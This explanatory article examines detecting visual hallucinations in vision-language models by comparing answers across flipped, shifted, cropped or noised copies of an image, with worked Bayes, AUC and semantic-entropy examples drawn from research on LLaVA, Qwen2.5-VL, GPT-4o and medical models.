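# Checking for visual hallucination by transforming the image and comparing a model's answers

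## Visual hallucination and transformed copies of an image

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes an image and some text and produces text, such as a caption or an answer to a question about the image. Some of what it writes has no basis in the image, and researchers call such statements visual hallucinations. They are hard to catch without knowing the correct answer. One check that doesn't require the correct answer is to make altered copies of the image (mirrored, rotated, shifted or cropped), ask the model the same question about each, and treat a changed answer as a warning of possible hallucination.

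In a typical case from *RITUAL*, Woo, Jang and colleagues (2024) used a photograph of a slice of pizza on a plate, a doll and a person's arm. They asked LLaVA-1.5, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, whether the picture contained a bottle. It answered, "Yes, there is a bottle visible in the image," although there was none. They then ran the model on the original and a randomly transformed copy, and added together the word probabilities from the two runs. This time the model answered no and listed the pizza, the doll and the arm. A simpler check is to ask the bottle question about a transformed copy alone, such as the mirrored photograph, and compare the two answers. A "no" after the earlier "yes" is a warning of hallucination, because both answers cannot be true of one photograph. *AutoHallusion* (2024), a program that generates test questions for these models, uses the same logic.

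Most measurements of the check were made on open models about the size of LLaVA-1.5 and on two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All of these are much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

### Hallucinations and other wrong answers

*Leveraging NTPs for Efficient Hallucination Detection in VLMs* (2025) defines a hallucination as any text from the model that does not accurately reflect what the image shows. Most lists of hallucination types start with objects that are not in the image, wrong attributes of objects, and wrong relations between objects. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples in which a model describes one car as two, a 1 mm tumour on a CT scan as 3 mm, and a giraffe standing far from a tree as eating its leaves.

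These lists classify counts and positions differently. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) puts quantity under attributes and position under relations, while *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing* puts both under attributes. The subject of a question matters more than its label. For example, a crop can remove a car from the image and so change the correct count, but a change of colour cannot.

It is hard to separate a hallucination from an ordinary mistake. *HALLUSIONBENCH* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses "language hallucination" for a conclusion the model reaches without the visual input, and "visual illusion" for a misreading of an image the model does use. Language hallucination comes from a language prior, which is the model's tendency to answer with what is usual in text and typical scenes, whatever the image shows. *Revealing Multi-View Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*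 (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a banana's colour, for which the model's prior knowledge supplies "yellow". *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) found the same pattern in older captioning systems. Those that hallucinated more tended to make errors in line with a language model's predictions, while those that hallucinated less tended to make the errors of an image model.

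*To See or To Please* (2026) describes telling the two apart by asking each question with the real image, a black image of the same size, random noise, and an unrelated picture. If the answer stays the same with the black image, the real image probably had little effect on it.

Many detection studies skip this step. *UHP Detection* (2026), which uses yes/no questions, counts any answer that disagrees with the dataset's label as a hallucination. So a published detection rate often measures how well a method finds wrong answers rather than hallucinations. A model that miscounts people in a distant crowd is counted as hallucinating even though it used the image. If a model reports a fridge because kitchens usually have one, its answer counts as correct when the kitchen happens to have one.

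The labels mostly come from a few standard tests:

- POPE, from Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, consists of yes/no questions about whether an object is present, and its absent objects are random ones, common ones, or ones that often appear together with something in the picture.
- CHAIR, from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, measures what share of the objects in a model's captions are missing from the pictures, or what share of the sentences contain such an object.
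- MME has yes/no questions in 14 subtasks, of which existence, count, position and colour serve as the hallucination tests.
- NaturalBench pairs every question with two photographs that call for different answers, so a model that ignores the image gets at least one of them wrong.

### How a picture becomes input

An image file goes through several steps before a model produces the first word of its answer, so the model does not receive the photograph as a person does.

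1. **Resizing.** Software scales the picture to a size that the model accepts. LLaVA-1.5 takes 336 by 336 pixels. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, ran the model InternVL3 at 448 by 448 pixels, which squeezes a wide photograph into a square. Qwen2.5-VL keeps the proportions, and they capped it at about a million pixels.
2. **Cutting.** The picture becomes a grid of small squares, called patches. At 448 by 448 pixels InternVL3 has 32 rows and 32 columns of them, each 14 pixels wide.
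3. **Encoding.** A network called a vision transformer turns each patch into a list of numbers. Left to itself it would treat a patch in nearly the same way wherever the patch lay, so it needs a position code as well. InternVL3 adds a learned set of numbers for each cell of the grid. Qwen2.5-VL rotates vectors computed from the patch by angles proportional to its row and column.
4. **Projection.** A further component converts the result into visual tokens, which have the same format as the language model's own word vectors. InternVL3 ends up with 256 of them for its 1,024 patches, and InstructBLIP, another model that Woo and colleagues tested, with 32 for the whole image.
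5. **Writing.** The language model receives the visual tokens and the question as one sequence. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one, appends it, and starts again.

In symbols, the token at step $t$ comes from

$$y_t \sim p(y_t \mid V, Q, y_{<t}),$$

where $V$ stands for the visual tokens, $Q$ for the question and $y_{<t}$ for everything the model has written so far. A wrong "yes" at the first step therefore becomes part of the input for the rest of the sentence. Errors can also start earlier. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, examined the language model, the vision encoder and the projector of LLaVA-like models as separate sources of hallucination.

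Shifting the 448-pixel picture two pixels to the left changes all 1,024 patches, except where the picture is a uniform colour. Each patch loses two columns of pixels on its left side and gains two on its right from the next patch, so a seventh of its content is new and the rest sits in a different place inside the patch. If the shift comes before the resizing, the effect is subtler but just as widespread. When a photograph 1,024 pixels wide is shrunk to 336, for example, the two-pixel shift becomes about two thirds of a pixel, and the pixel values change slightly wherever there is detail.

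A model's answer can flip after a change to the image that a person would barely notice. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" The model answered yes, then answered no after they shifted the image two pixels to the left. The shift changed the probability by a large amount, so the flip was not due to a near-even split between yes and no. The probability changed again at other small offsets.

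On an even grid, a mirror flip leaves the patch borders in place, but, as Cui and colleagues point out, it simultaneously reverses the content of each patch, gives that content a new position code and changes the order of the visual tokens. They separated these effects by leaving every pixel in place and mirroring only the column numbers in the vision transformer's position code. On left–right questions from CV-Bench, a set of questions about spatial layout, this edit alone produced the same answer as a real flip 84.3 to 93.2 percent of the time across Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3-2B. Some of that agreement is due to general disruption, since there are only two possible answers and shifting the code by half the grid also flipped most of them. Even so, the models' answers about left and right seem to depend largely on the position numbers attached to the patches, which a flip reassigns.

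### The usual transformations

Geometric transformations change where pixels lie:

- A horizontal flip swaps left and right, as a mirror does.
- A vertical flip swaps top and bottom.
- A rotation turns the picture. Woo and colleagues allowed any angle; Rosenfeld and colleagues kept to 30 degrees either way and enlarged the canvas so that no corner fell off.
- A shift slides the picture sideways. In the butterfly study the shifts went up to 16 pixels, and columns that left at one edge came back at the other.
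- A crop cuts away the margins, and often enlarges what remains to the old size.
- Padding adds a blank border.
- Rescaling makes the whole picture larger or smaller, for instance nine tenths of its former size.

Appearance transformations leave positions alone and change pixel values:

- Blur averages neighbouring pixels and wipes out fine detail.
- Noise adds random amounts to the pixel values.
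- Colour jitter changes brightness, contrast, saturation and hue at random.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also printed red text such as *Answer "Yes"* across the middle of their pictures. This change belongs in neither group because it adds new content.

How strongly an image is transformed matters as much as which transformation is used. Woo and colleagues added noise to images on a scale where 1,000 steps leave almost nothing but noise. At 50 steps the scene was still intact, and the noisy copy was useful as a second view. At 999 steps there was hardly any scene left to ask about. The transformation also has to suit the question. The correct answer should either stay the same (invariance) or change in a known way (equivariance), as when mirroring an image turns "left" into "right".

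A view is any copy of the image that goes to the model, including the untouched original. Papers on hallucination use "multi-view" in other senses. Park and colleagues use it to mean several cameras. Their test set, MVH-Bench, has 4,800 questions about scenes filmed from first-person and third-person positions. In a typical error, the person in the white top is pointing at flowers, but the model reports the watering can that somebody else is holding. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Look, Compare, Decide*, use a single unaltered picture. The "views" in their method, MVP, come from three prompts that ask the model to describe the overall scene, the ordinary content and the fine details. LLaVA-1.5 mentioned an average of 36.66 objects per image across all three descriptions, against 16.43 in the description of ordinary content alone. Neither study transforms the image, so their results are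 no evidence for or against the check.

### Random answers and the AUC score

An answer can change even when the picture does not. Language models usually pick each token by lot, according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how much the lot matters. If $z_i$ is the model's raw score for token $i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

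If a model answers "yes" 60 percent of the time and "no" 40 percent at temperature 1, "yes" rises to about 69 percent at temperature 0.5 and falls to about 55 percent at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always picks the most likely token. Resampling means asking the same question about the unchanged image several times with random choice switched on. Ten tries at temperature 1 would give about six yeses and four noes, even though the image was not flipped or cropped.

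Rosenfeld and colleagues turned random sampling off, so the change in the butterfly answer came from the shift. Woo and colleagues left it on, so part of the difference in the pizza example may be due to chance. Some methods, such as *HEDGE* (Gautam, 2025), deliberately combine resampling with distorted copies of the image. *HEDGE* reports the most reliable signal with a moderate number of samples, about 10 to 15. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee repeatable answers from a commercial model. Guan and colleagues used GPT-4 to mark other models' answers, found that its verdicts varied even at that setting, and averaged three runs.

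A detector has to turn disagreement between answers into a score, whatever the source of the disagreement. Studies usually grade these scores by AUC (also written AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. For example, suppose a detector scores each of five answers by the number of altered copies, out of ten, on which the answer changed. Two of the answers are hallucinations, with scores of 7 and 3, and the other three are correct, with scores of 4, 1 and 0. The 7 is higher than all three correct scores, and the 3 is higher than the 1 and the 0 but lower than the 4. The hallucination therefore scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.83. (A tie would count as half.) Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.0.

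For comparison, *HALP* (2026) reports an AUC of up to 0.93 on Gemma-3-12B, Phi-4-VL and Molmo 7B. Its detector requires access to the model's internal activations before the model generates its first word, whereas comparing answers across copies requires only the answers.

AUC measures how well the answers are ranked but doesn't set a threshold for flagging them. In the example, flagging every answer with three or more changes catches both hallucinations but also flags one of the three correct answers. Raising the threshold to five avoids the false alarm but misses one of the hallucinations.

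## Why a changed answer suggests a hallucination

If two answers about one photograph contradict each other, at least one is false. *AutoHallusion* relies on this because its answer key is unreliable. The program pastes objects into pictures or erases them, and when an edit goes wrong, the recorded answer is wrong too. A contradiction between two of the model's answers still reveals an error. In one case, GPT-4V replied that no smartphone was visible. When the next question began by mentioning that there was a person in the image, GPT-4V replied that the person seemed to be holding a smartphone while running.

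A contradiction between the two answers doesn't show which one is false. If only the second is wrong, the check flags a correct first answer as a possible hallucination. Both can be wrong when the question has more than two possible answers. For example, a model might count four sheep in one version of the image and five in the other when there are actually six.

A changed answer also doesn't show what kind of error the model made. When *AutoHallusion* pasted objects 100 pixels wide into pictures of 1,024 pixels, GPT-4V-Turbo contradicted itself in 97.5 percent of cases, compared with 79 percent for objects 400 pixels wide. The paper attributes the difference to the image encoder, which handles small objects poorly, and classes such errors as visual illusions, not hallucinations. So even a count of definite contradictions can include both illusions and hallucinations.

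Even if one of these answers is false, concluding that the first is probably a hallucination requires further assumptions. Most of these assumptions predate vision-language models.

### Ancestors in software testing and image classification

A tester normally compares a program's output with the correct output, but for many programs nobody knows the correct output. Testers call this the oracle problem. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed running the program again on a related input and checking whether the two outputs are consistent.

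Chen and colleagues give the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network without one-way links. A faulty version returns a route of length 34 from c to a. On a large network it is hard to tell whether 34 is right, but the shortest distance from a to c must be the same, so the tester swaps the start and the end and runs the program again. Chen and colleagues reasoned that a faulty program would most likely make a different error with the points swapped and so give a different length. The hallucination check depends on a similar guess about how errors behave.

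Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write the general rule, a metamorphic relation, as an implication:

$$\mathcal{R}_i(x_1, \dots, x_n) \Rightarrow \mathcal{R}_o(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)).$$

If the inputs satisfy the relation $\mathcal{R}_i$, the outputs must satisfy the relation $\mathcal{R}_o$. For the bottle question, $\mathcal{R}_i$ holds when $x_2$ is the mirrored copy of $x_1$ with the same question, and $\mathcal{R}_o$ requires equal answers. For a question about left and right, $\mathcal{R}_o$ would require opposite answers.

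A software tester uses a violation to learn whether the program has a fault anywhere, but a user of the hallucination check wants to know whether a particular answer is false. Cho and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. It first answered "neutral", then answered after a paraphrase that the sentence did follow. The test had found a fault in GPT-4, but "neutral" was correct, and a user who took the change as a warning about that answer would have wrongly rejected it.

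The same thing happens by design in *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (Yousaf, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026), which tests two older open models, BLIP and CLIP, for robots that collect litter under water. A program searches for the smallest combination of changes, such as rotations of up to 5 degrees and shifts of up to 3 percent, that makes the largest difference to the output. The researchers wanted new failures, so they started from 30 pictures that BLIP had already classified correctly. When BLIP then changed its classification, the change revealed a weakness, but it would have been a false alarm if taken as a sign that the original classification was wrong.

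The method's other source is test-time augmentation, in which an image classifier labels several altered copies of a picture and software combines the results. *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation* (Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues, 2020) describes an early, well-known version by Krizhevsky and colleagues, who cut five patches from each picture, mirrored them, and averaged the classifier's probabilities over the ten patches. The average is usually a little more accurate than a single prediction. However, with the classifier ResNet-18 on the photo collection ImageNet, a little over a third of the labels that the averaging changed became wrong. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) reports that on medical images, standard augmentation raised accuracy in only one of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Flips and other geometric changes did more damage than changes of intensity.

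Averaging removes the disagreement between predictions on different copies. Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018), in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, used that disagreement to detect errors. Their paper shows a classifier that is almost fully confident about two photographs but wrong about one of them. On flipped, blurred, grey or higher-contrast copies, its probabilities barely change for the photograph it classified correctly, but change a lot for the other. So stability across copies can help identify errors that the confidence on a single picture doesn't reveal.

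In *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019) measured how much a classifier's probabilities changed after a mirror flip alone. This detected errors very well in images that an attacker had altered to fool the classifier. For ordinary mistakes, the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped much more, so the researchers added a small trained network to separate them better. Hallucinations are ordinary mistakes in this sense, because nobody has tampered with the image.

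### The argument in four premises

With these parts in place, the argument for the check runs as follows:

1. The transformation leaves the correct answer to the question unchanged.
2. A model that draws its answer from the image will repeat the answer on the transformed copy.
3. A model that hallucinates its answer will tend not to repeat it.
4. The comparison of the two answers recognises real disagreement.

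If all four hold, a changed answer is evidence of hallucination. None of them is safe in general.

Whether a transformation is harmless depends on both the question and the picture. Shanmugam and colleagues show a photograph labelled "palace" that became "dome" after augmentation, because the crops emphasised part of the building over the whole. Bahat and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled definition of a "natural" transformation and choose by intuition. They justify the mirror flip by the left–right symmetry of the world, an argument that works for a dog but not for a street sign. The same problem arises in software testing, where *Towards a Complete Metamorphic Testing Pipeline* (2023) points out that a violation may come from a relation that does not apply to the input rather than from a fault in the program. Cho and colleagues checked 937 violations by hand and found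 that about 60 percent were real faults. They traced most of the others to inherent limits of metamorphic testing of language.

Even a grounded answer can change when the image is transformed. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' monarch butterfly example, a two-pixel shift was enough to change the answer. A model can look at the right part of an image and still interpret it differently when the image is divided into patches differently. Training on flipped pictures doesn't necessarily prevent this. Bahat and colleagues note that a classifier may learn each version as a separate example of the same class, without learning that the two must always get the same output. Their detector worked about equally well on classifiers trained with and without flips, so a model's stability can't be inferred from how it was trained.

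The third premise is the boldest, and it is weak for answers that come from the language prior. Such an answer, like "yellow" for a banana, hardly depends on the image, so mirroring the image will hardly change it. The evidence from image classifiers does not address this weakness, because a classifier has only the image as input and its errors are misreadings of it.

The premise is more plausible for hallucinations that start from something in the picture, such as a shadow that looks a bit like a bottle. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the Qwen3-VL, Gemma-3 and LLaVA-OneVision families and found signs of this on POPE's hardest questions, which ask about absent objects that often accompany the visible ones. With a blank picture, the models answered "no" almost every time, so the false "yes" answers on real pictures could not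 have come from the text alone. Shifts, rotations and similar changes pushed these false answers towards "no". They also pushed some correct "yes" answers towards "no", so a change that exposes a hallucination can also make a correct answer wrong.

"Yes" and "no" answers are trivial to compare, but sentences are difficult. "A dog on a sofa" and "a puppy on a red couch" agree, though a program that matches words would count them as different. "Several people" is compatible with "four people" but not with "one person". *AutoHallusion* used GPT-4V-Turbo to judge answers, and a manual inspection of its successful cases confirmed 92.6 percent of the evaluations. Numerical outputs need a threshold instead. Yousaf and colleagues tried thresholds of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points for how much CLIP's confidence had to change to count as a failure. Comparing only the answers can also miss a large change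 in the model's confidence. If the probability of "yes" drops from 0.95 to 0.55, the answer is still "yes".

### How much a changed answer tells

Premises 2 and 3 claim that grounded answers rarely change and hallucinated ones often do. The strength of the check depends on how large that difference is, and on how common hallucinations are in the first place. Three numbers describe this:

- $r$ is the share of the model's answers that are hallucinations.
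- $h$ is the chance that a hallucinated answer changes on the transformed copy.
- $f$ is the chance that a grounded answer changes.

Hallucinated answers that change make up a share $hr$ of all answers, and grounded answers that change make up $f(1-r)$. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a changed answer was a hallucination:

$$P(\text{hallucination} \mid \text{change}) = \frac{hr}{hr + f(1-r)}.$$

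Suppose, for illustration, that 200 of a model's 1,000 answers are hallucinations, and that half the hallucinated answers and a tenth of the grounded ones change. The check flags 100 hallucinated answers and 80 grounded ones, so 56 percent of the flagged answers are hallucinations. It passes the other 100 hallucinations along with 720 grounded answers, so 12 percent of the unchanged answers are hallucinations. The table varies the assumptions, again for 1,000 answers.

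| $r$ | $h$ | $f$ | Hallucinated answers flagged | Grounded answers flagged | Chance that a flagged answer is a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 100 | 80 | 56% |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 10 | 80 | 11% |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 25 | 95 | 21% |
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 10 | 98 | 9% |

When $h$ equals $f$, the result is $r$. A fifth of the flagged answers are hallucinations, the same share as among all answers, so the user learns nothing from the second run. When $h$ is smaller than $f$, a changed answer is a sign of grounding. This is plausible because a model that mostly hallucinates from its language prior could have a very low $h$.

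The last two rows keep $h$ and $f$ as they were in the first and make hallucinations rarer. With one hallucination in 50 answers, ten out of every eleven flags are false alarms, even though hallucinated answers are still five times as likely to change. The formula is easier to use here in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{hallucination} \mid \text{change})}{P(\text{grounded} \mid \text{change})} = \frac{h}{f} \cdot \frac{r}{1-r}.$$

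A flag is more likely right than wrong only if $h/f$ exceeds $(1-r)/r$, which is 4 at $r = 0.2$ and 49 at $r = 0.02$. As models improve and $r$ falls, the check therefore gets less useful unless $f$ falls at a similar pace. But $f$ may not fall that fast. In the tests by Wani and colleagues, larger models of the same family generally answered more questions correctly but did not change their answers less often.

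If we count every wrong answer as a hallucination and every correct one as grounded, Rosenfeld and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on NaturalBench imply an $h$ of about 0.60 and an $f$ of about 0.21. Of the changed answers, 44 percent were wrong.

Those values come from 27 altered versions of each picture, and an answer counted as unstable if it changed on any one of them. Under this rule, using more copies catches more hallucinations but also flags more grounded answers. Suppose each copy changes a hallucinated answer with a chance of 0.2 and a grounded one with a chance of 0.05, independently of the other copies. With one copy and $r = 0.2$, half the flags are right. With ten copies, the check flags 89 percent of hallucinated answers ($h = 0.89$) and 40 percent of grounded ones ($f = 0.40$), so only 36 percent of the flags are right. Real copies are not independent, since a picture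 that confuses the model in one version probably confuses it in others, so $h$ and $f$ would rise more slowly in practice.

### Checks that change the question

Other consistency checks use an unchanged image or no image. SelfCheckGPT, a method for text models, samples several answers to the same question. *Grounding or Guessing?* (2025) describes SelfCheckGPT's basic assumption that facts the model knows come out the same each time, while hallucinations diverge. This assumption is close to premises 2 and 3 and can fail in the same way. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) describes a legal question on which the model repeated nearly the same hallucination every time. SelfCheckGPT scored the hallucinated answer 0.1 on a scale where 1 means certain hallucination.

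Their own method, MetaQA, has the model write several restatements and several negations of its answer, then asks it about each one separately. A model that has learned the fact should accept the restatements and reject the negations. In the legal example, the model confirmed none of the reworded claims, and the score was 1.0. Across three sets of factual questions, MetaQA did better than SelfCheckGPT on GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Mistral-7B. On Mistral-7B, for example, its average F1 score was 0.435, compared with 0.205 for SelfCheckGPT. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of hallucinations caught. The improvement is large, but MetaQA is still not a very reliable detector.

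Rewording the question can be combined with changing the picture. In the study by Rosenfeld and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 79 percent of the NaturalBench questions correctly. Among answers that stayed the same through every change to the picture, 88 percent were correct. Among those that also stayed the same through every rewording, 89 percent were correct. Adding the rewordings reduced the share of stable answers from 71 to 55 percent, so for this model at least, they mostly flagged more answers without making the remaining ones much more likely to be correct.

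Another approach compares a long description with short answers. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* has a model write a caption, splits the caption into single claims, and asks a yes/no question about each. LLaVA-1.5-7B described a living room with a dining table and a potted plant on the floor. When asked directly whether there was a dining table and whether there was a potted plant, it correctly answered "no" both times.

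When a caption and a short answer disagree, this check trusts the short answer. A model captioning a living room can add things that living rooms usually contain, while a yes/no question asks it about only one thing. The researchers tested the rule by hand on 100 short questions per model. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, "no" was right 94 percent of the time for the existence of objects, 80 percent for attributes and 77 percent for relations. The figures for "yes" were similar. They then trained the model to prefer captions that agreed with its short answers, and its hallucination rate on the AMBER benchmark fell from 36.4 to 10.3 percent.

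No comparable rule exists for a photograph and its mirror image, because the question is the same and equally hard both times. The answer for the original photograph isn't always the right one, though it may seem more natural to trust. In the pizza example, the model hallucinated the bottle when it was shown the original.

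## Scoring disagreement, and what changing the image adds to asking again

A detector that compares answers from two views only has to check whether the answer changed, but one that compares ten has to score splits such as 7 to 3. If the answers are free text, the detector also has to determine whether "a cup" and "a mug" count as different answers. Resampling, or asking again about the same image, can change answers too, so altered copies are worth using only if they expose errors that resampling misses.

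### From a share of changed answers to semantic entropy

The simplest score is the answer-change rate, which is the share of views whose answer differs from the original one:

$$\text{change rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[a_i \neq a_0]$$

Here $a_0$ is the answer for the original image, $a_i$ is the answer for copy $i$, and the bracket is 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model says that a picture contains a bottle, then answers "yes" on seven altered copies and "no" on three. The rate is 0.3. If the model had first said "no", the same ten answers would give 0.7. RadFlag, a detector for medical vision-language models, applies this formula to resampled answers instead of answers about altered copies.

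Entropy measures how widely a set of answers spreads, and no answer has a special role in it. If $p_j$ is the share of answers of kind $j$, then

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j.$$

For the ten bottle answers, $H = -0.7\ln 0.7 - 0.3\ln 0.3 = 0.61$ nats (the unit for entropy with natural logarithms). An even split gives 0.69, the maximum for two distinct answers, and ten different answers give 2.30. Seven noes and three yeses also give 0.61, whichever answer the user received first.

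The two scores can therefore disagree sharply. If the model answers "yes" on the original and "no" on all ten copies, the change rate is 1.0, but the entropy of the ten copies is zero. Including the original raises the entropy only to 0.30, half that of a 7-to-3 split. The scores differ because the change rate measures how well the original answer holds up across the copies, while entropy measures how evenly the model's answers are split.

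Both scores need a rule for when two answers are the same. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) grouped free-text answers by meaning and then computed the entropy over the groups. They designed this measure, semantic entropy, to detect what they call confabulations, the subset of hallucinations that are both wrong and arbitrary. A model that repeats the same wrong answer every time gets a score of zero.

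There are two common ways to form the groups. With mutual entailment, a language model compares answers in pairs and groups two only if each implies the other. "There is one polyp" and "a single polyp is visible" would be grouped together. "A red car" implies "a car", but "a car" doesn't imply "a red car", so those two stay apart. The other way uses a sentence encoder, which turns each answer into a list of numbers (an embedding), and groups answers whose embeddings are similar enough. The encoder runs once per answer and takes little compute, while mutual entailment needs a judgement on every pair. But similarity doesn't directly test for contradiction, so "left lung" and "right lung" may end up in the same group.

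The method used to group answers can noticeably change the results. In Gautam's tests of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on radiology questions with short labels as answers, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.772 with entailment and 0.651 with embeddings when the question was attached to each answer before grouping. Without the question, the figures were 0.764 and 0.778. The model's answers were the same in all four cases. Attaching the same question to every answer probably made their embeddings too similar.

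Researchers also define the entropy in different ways. Some weight each group by the model's probabilities for its answers, while others count the answers and call the result discrete semantic entropy. Some use base-10 logarithms, which give the 7-to-3 split a score of 0.27. Gautam's printed formula has an extra exponential that exaggerates the larger group's weight, so the same split scores about 0.09 if all ten answers are equally likely. A threshold from one study therefore can't be used in another without checking that both define entropy the same way.

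### What asking again achieves alone

Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, tested resampling on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 without changing any image. They asked each model 706 questions about radiology images, 15 times each at temperature 1, and had the same model group its answers by mutual entailment. They then discarded every question whose answers had an entropy above 0.3 on the base-10 scale. GPT-4o's accuracy was 51.7 percent on all the questions and 76.3 percent on the 334 that remained.

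The paper's figures also give the two rates that Bayes' rule needs, if we count every wrong answer as a hallucination. The filter removed 262 of GPT-4o's 341 wrong answers, which makes $h$ about 0.77, and 110 of its 365 correct ones, which makes $f$ about 0.30. For GPT-4.1 the same threshold removed only half of the wrong answers and 12 percent of the correct ones. Its accuracy rose from 54.8 to 68.3 percent. (The abstract has 63.8, but the results for the two datasets and the stated gain of 13.5 points both give 68.3.)

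The threshold is lenient, since fifteen answers can split 9 to 6 between two meanings and still score 0.29. But many of the errors that passed would also have passed a stricter threshold. On questions about what abnormality an image showed, GPT-4.1 was right 12.8 percent of the time. After filtering, 31 of those questions remained, and it got three right. In another case, GPT-4o kept giving the same wrong answer, "Noncontrast MRI". Asking again can't reveal errors that the model repeats, so an altered image would have to expose them.

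### Vision-Amplified Semantic Entropy

Vision-Amplified Semantic Entropy (VASE) compares two sets of sampled answers, one about the clean image and one about distorted copies. Its developers, Liao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *UniVRSE*, later extended it from short answers to whole medical reports. The extended method splits a report into single claims, writes a question for each and scores the claims separately. The score is

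$$\text{VASE} = H\big(\text{softmax}(s_\text{clean} + a\,(s_\text{clean} - s_\text{noisy}))\big),$$

where $s_\text{clean}$ and $s_\text{noisy}$ hold the share of each meaning in the two sets, and $a$ controls how much the difference between them counts. Softmax is the formula that also turns a model's raw token scores into probabilities.

Suppose $a = 1$ and a model's clean answers split 80 to 20, so that $s_\text{clean} = (0.8, 0.2)$. If the distorted copies give the same split, the difference is zero, softmax turns (0.8, 0.2) into (0.65, 0.35), and the entropy is 0.65. If the distorted copies give (0.5, 0.5), softmax turns (1.1, −0.1) into (0.77, 0.23), and the entropy falls to 0.54. If they give (0.2, 0.8), it falls to 0.41. The more the distortion pulls the model away from its preferred answer, the lower the hallucination score VASE gives, whereas the simple check treats the same change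 as a warning sign.

This agrees with Liao and colleagues' explanation. They argue that if an answer is just as likely on a degraded image, the model is probably relying on its language prior. An answer that comes from the image should become less likely when noise hides the details.

However, the formula behaves differently when all the clean answers have one meaning. If all the distorted answers have that meaning too, there is only one group and the score is zero. A language prior strong enough to produce "yes" every time therefore gets the lowest possible score, although VASE is meant to catch this kind of error. If one distorted answer in ten has a second meaning, the score rises to 0.54, but it is only 0.37 with five in ten and 0.19 with all ten. VASE now treats any new meaning as suspicious, as the simple check does, but a complete reversal raises the score less than one stray answer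 does. VASE therefore interprets a change in one of two opposite ways, depending on whether the model's answers already varied on the clean image.

Which reading makes sense depends on whether the evidence survives the alteration. Suppose a model reports a fracture on an X-ray. If heavy noise hides the fracture line, a grounded answer should change, and an answer that stays the same looks like a guess. If the X-ray is only mirrored, the fracture is still visible and a grounded answer should stay the same.

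Luo, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Epistemic Uncertainty in MLLMs via Causal-Invariant Masking*, took care that it does. An object detector finds the things that matter to the question, and the program crops the picture to a box around all of them, so that their surroundings and relations to each other remain. A model that used the right evidence should then give the same answers as before. The score, called semantic divergence, measures how far the answers moved:

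$$D = \sum_s P(s \mid v') \ln \frac{P(s \mid v')}{P(s \mid v)},$$

where $v$ is the original image, $v'$ the crop, and $s$ runs over the meanings. For the three cases worked above, $D$ is 0, 0.22 and 0.83, so it rises exactly where VASE falls. On AdVQA, a deliberately difficult question set, the method reached an AUC of 0.768. Semantic entropy reached 0.755 on InternVL2-8B and 0.736 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the improvement is real but not large. The approach also has an obvious dependence on the detector. If the box leaves out something relevant, a grounded answer may change for a good reason.

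VASE's alterations fall between these cases. Liao and colleagues cropped images to no less than 90 percent of their area, rotated them by up to 10 degrees, shifted them by up to 10 percent, and changed brightness and contrast. Most findings should survive these changes. They also added noise, which can hide small details. Asadi, Nedaee and colleagues (2026) tested how much these distortions affect medical models in *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain*. In three of four models, the log-probabilities of answers with the real image and with a distorted one had a correlation above 0.99. They concluded that the distortions may be too weak to remove the visual information, in which case the argument behind VASE would not apply. But the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it was still 0.96 to 0.98 in the same three models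 with no image at all, so most of it has little to do with the picture.

### One sample and ten samples

Gautam's *HEDGE* compares RadFlag, semantic entropy and VASE on the same answers. The answers come from LLaVA-Med-v1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, which both have about 7 billion parameters, and from the smaller MedGemma-4B. The models were asked 451 questions from VQA-RAD about radiology images and 500 from KvasirVQA-x1 about endoscopy images of the digestive tract.

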